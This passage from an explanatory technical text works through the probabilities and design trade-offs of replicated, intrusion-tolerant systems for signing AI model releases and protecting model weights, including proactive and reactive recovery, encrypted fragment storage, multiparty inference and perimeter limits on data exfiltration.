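and over twelve months it is 1 − 0.9477¹² ≈ 47.5%. With weekly recovery, each node's chance of compromise in a week is 1 − 0.9^(12/52) ≈ 2.4%. The chance of losing two or more in the same week is about 0.34%, and over 52 weeks this comes to about 16%.

Two compromised nodes exceed the budget, but the attacker needs a third node to release an altered model under the three-signature rule. The last column gives the chance of that.

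| Recovery of the four nodes | Two or more compromised at once | Three or more compromised at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 68% |
| Monthly | 47.5% | 4.4% |
| Weekly | 16% | 0.3% |

Without recovery, the four-node design is more likely to exceed its fault budget than a single node is to be compromised. Its chance of releasing an altered model is 68%, only slightly lower than the single node's 72%. Replication alone therefore gives the company almost no extra protection, despite requiring four times as many machines. Recovery helps because the attacker must compromise several nodes within a short period.

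### Proactive recovery

Restoring every node on a schedule, as Castro and Liskov did in 2002, is called proactive recovery. In a procedure that Verissimo and colleagues describe, a protected component on each machine does the following:

1. It shuts down the operating system.
2. It compares the operating system's code with a stored hash, and replaces the code from a read-only copy if they differ.
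3. It does the same for the service's own code.
4. It restarts the machine and waits while the service obtains clean data from other replicas, if its own may be corrupt.

The company should also replace any signing key that the attacker could have copied. Otherwise, the attacker can keep signing as that node from another computer. If the nodes hold shares of one key, they can refresh the shares without changing the public key.

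Recovery must also remove the weakness that let the attacker in, or the attacker can repeat the attack within minutes. The calculation uses a fresh 10% chance of compromise each month, which is too optimistic if the restored node has the same flaw. Verissimo and colleagues recommend changing something at each recovery, such as where code and data are stored in memory, so that what the attacker learned from the last attack is less useful.

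A compromised node can sabotage its own recovery, and an attacker can postpone a node's scheduled recovery by slowing its clock. Verissimo and colleagues report that no system of this kind can guarantee that it will avoid exhaustion unless it relies on some time limits. They propose running recovery in a protected component with a reliable clock, while the rest of the system may be as slow or as compromised as the budget allows. In their simulations, timing attacks made ordinary recovery much less effective but did not affect the protected version.

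Castro and Liskov's recovery scheme needed this trust. According to Bessani and colleagues, it was the first Byzantine protocol to assume a trusted component in each node, and later research found that it lacked the surrounding architecture needed to make recovery dependable.

The protected component must also recover nodes before an attacker can compromise f + 1 of them. If it starts a recovery at least every seven days and finishes within one day, the system is secure only if the attacker needs more than eight days to compromise that many. Designers have to estimate the attacker's speed in advance, and an attacker may be faster than expected.

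Reactive recovery helps with fast attackers by restoring a node as soon as monitoring suggests an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, treat this decision like choosing when to replace a machine that may be faulty. A controller on each node uses security alerts to estimate the probability that the node is compromised. They prove that restoring the node once this probability passes a threshold minimises cost. A second, system-wide controller decides when to add nodes. In tests with ten types of intrusion, they report better availability and lower costs than existing designs. Their model assumes that attackers cannot reach the controllers, so the controllers become part of the trusted core.

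A node that is restarting cannot vote, so Hammar and Stadler's hybrid design needs at least 2f + 1 + k nodes if up to k recover at once. In a group with fixed membership and no trusted counters, a recovering node is like He and Yu's honest voter who fails to support a valid action. Their condition N > 3f + 2u then requires at least six nodes to tolerate one compromised node and one recovering node. The release company could avoid the two extra nodes by restoring nodes between releases and accepting an occasional delay.

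### Every copy is another place to steal from

An attacker must take several nodes to change a result, but only one to steal a secret that they all hold. Suppose 300 inference servers hold the model's weights and each has a 0.1% chance a year of losing them to a thief. The chance that the weights are stolen from at least one server is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Recovery can't undo the loss. Reinstalling a server evicts the attacker, but the attacker keeps the copy.

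The company can reduce the number of machines that need the secret weights. Verissimo and colleagues describe an architecture by Yin and colleagues that separates ordering requests from executing them. To tolerate f compromised nodes, ordering takes 3f + 1 nodes, which can be cheap machines, and execution takes only 2f + 1. If f is one, three machines would need the weights instead of four. An optional filter of (f + 1)² more nodes, four in this case, prevents a compromised executing node from leaking confidential data.

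Stored weights are easier to protect because no node has to compute with them. In the cAVID scheme, which Verissimo and colleagues also describe, the owner encrypts a file and encodes it as n fragments, any f + 1 of which can rebuild it. Each node stores one fragment, and the nodes jointly control the decryption key. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. With four nodes and tolerance for one compromised node (f = 1), each node would store 70 GB. The total would be 280 GB, compared with 560 GB for four full copies. An attacker who takes over one node would get half of an encrypted file and no usable key.

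This protection ends when a server loads the model, because an ordinary inference server needs the complete, unencrypted weights in its processors' memory. An attacker who controls the server at that moment can copy them, however well the company protected the stored version.

### Computing with weights that no machine holds

In principle, several machines can run a model while each holds only a share of the weights, just as FROST nodes sign without assembling a key. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into 3 and 4, and two machines must multiply it by an input of 5. One computes 3 × 5 = 15 and the other computes 4 × 5 = 20. Their results add up to the right answer, 35, and neither machine has learned the weight.

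The next layer is harder. If the machines revealed the 35, either could divide it by 5 and recover the weight, so they have to keep the result in shares of 15 and 20. Multiplying it by a second weight, split into 6 and 2, means computing

(6 + 2) × (15 + 20).

The first machine can compute 6 × 15 alone, and the second can compute 2 × 20. But 6 × 20 and 2 × 15 each combine numbers held by different machines, so the machines must exchange disguised values to compute them. A language model repeats this through dozens of layers, and the operations between the multiplications, such as comparisons, typically take several exchanges each.

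The delays add up. If a model has 80 layers and each needs 20 exchanges, one token takes 1,600 exchanges. At 1 millisecond each, the machines spend 1.6 seconds per token waiting for the network. Placing them in distant data centres, 30 milliseconds apart, protects them from a shared break-in but raises the wait to 48 seconds per token.

In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters split among three machines. It also assumed that all three would follow the protocol. Newer systems may be much faster, but they would have to improve enormously to serve ordinary traffic. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a single machine compute on encrypted numbers without exchanging messages, but each operation takes far more computation than it would on unencrypted numbers.

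Operators can use partial measures that take fewer resources. Protected processors keep weights encrypted in memory and run only slightly slower, though the user must trust the manufacturer. Splitting a model by layers, as in Agora, exposes only part of its weights on each machine. But any one machine can then corrupt the answer, unless several machines hold the same layers and check one another's results.

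### The case for a perimeter

Perimeter security protects secrets on every machine, including secrets in use, which voting cannot do. For example, a firewall could limit each inference server's outgoing traffic to 1 GB a day, which is ample for text replies. A thief on one server would then need 140 days to copy out the 140 GB of weights. The fleet as a whole should also have a limit, since a thief who controlled all 300 servers could take a different portion from each and finish in half a day.

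Firewalls, patches and careful administration also make replication work better by reducing each node's chance of compromise. If they cut that chance from 10% a month to 1%, a single node's yearly risk falls from 72% to 11%. With four nodes and monthly recovery, the yearly risk that two or more are compromised in the same month falls from 47.5% to 0.7%. The replicated design's risk falls by a larger factor because the attacker has to compromise two nodes within a month.

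A perimeter is also cheaper to run than a set of varied replicas, and Bessani and colleagues note that the supply of suitably different products is limited. A company with a fixed security budget may have to look after each of four nodes less carefully than it would a single node. For example, the monthly chance of compromise might be 1% for a single node but 4% for each of four.

| Design | Chance within a year |
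|---|---|
| One node at 1% a month is compromised | 11% |
| Two or more of four nodes at 4% are compromised at once, without recovery | 50% |
| The same, with monthly recovery | 10% |
| Three or more of the four are compromised at once, with monthly recovery | 0.3% |

Without recovery, the company is much safer with the single node than with the four. With monthly recovery, the number of compromised nodes in the group of four exceeds what the group can tolerate about as often as the single node is compromised, but the group is far less likely to release an altered model.

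A single well-guarded node is therefore better if the company can't regularly restore multiple nodes or give them separate administrators. Four machines controlled by one person give an attacker more ways in without adding an obstacle. A single node is also better where secrecy matters more than integrity, as on a machine that only stores a backup of the weights, or where staff can quickly notice and reverse a wrong decision. The company might reasonably let one guarded server choose which test version its own engineers see, and keep the four-node vote for public releases.
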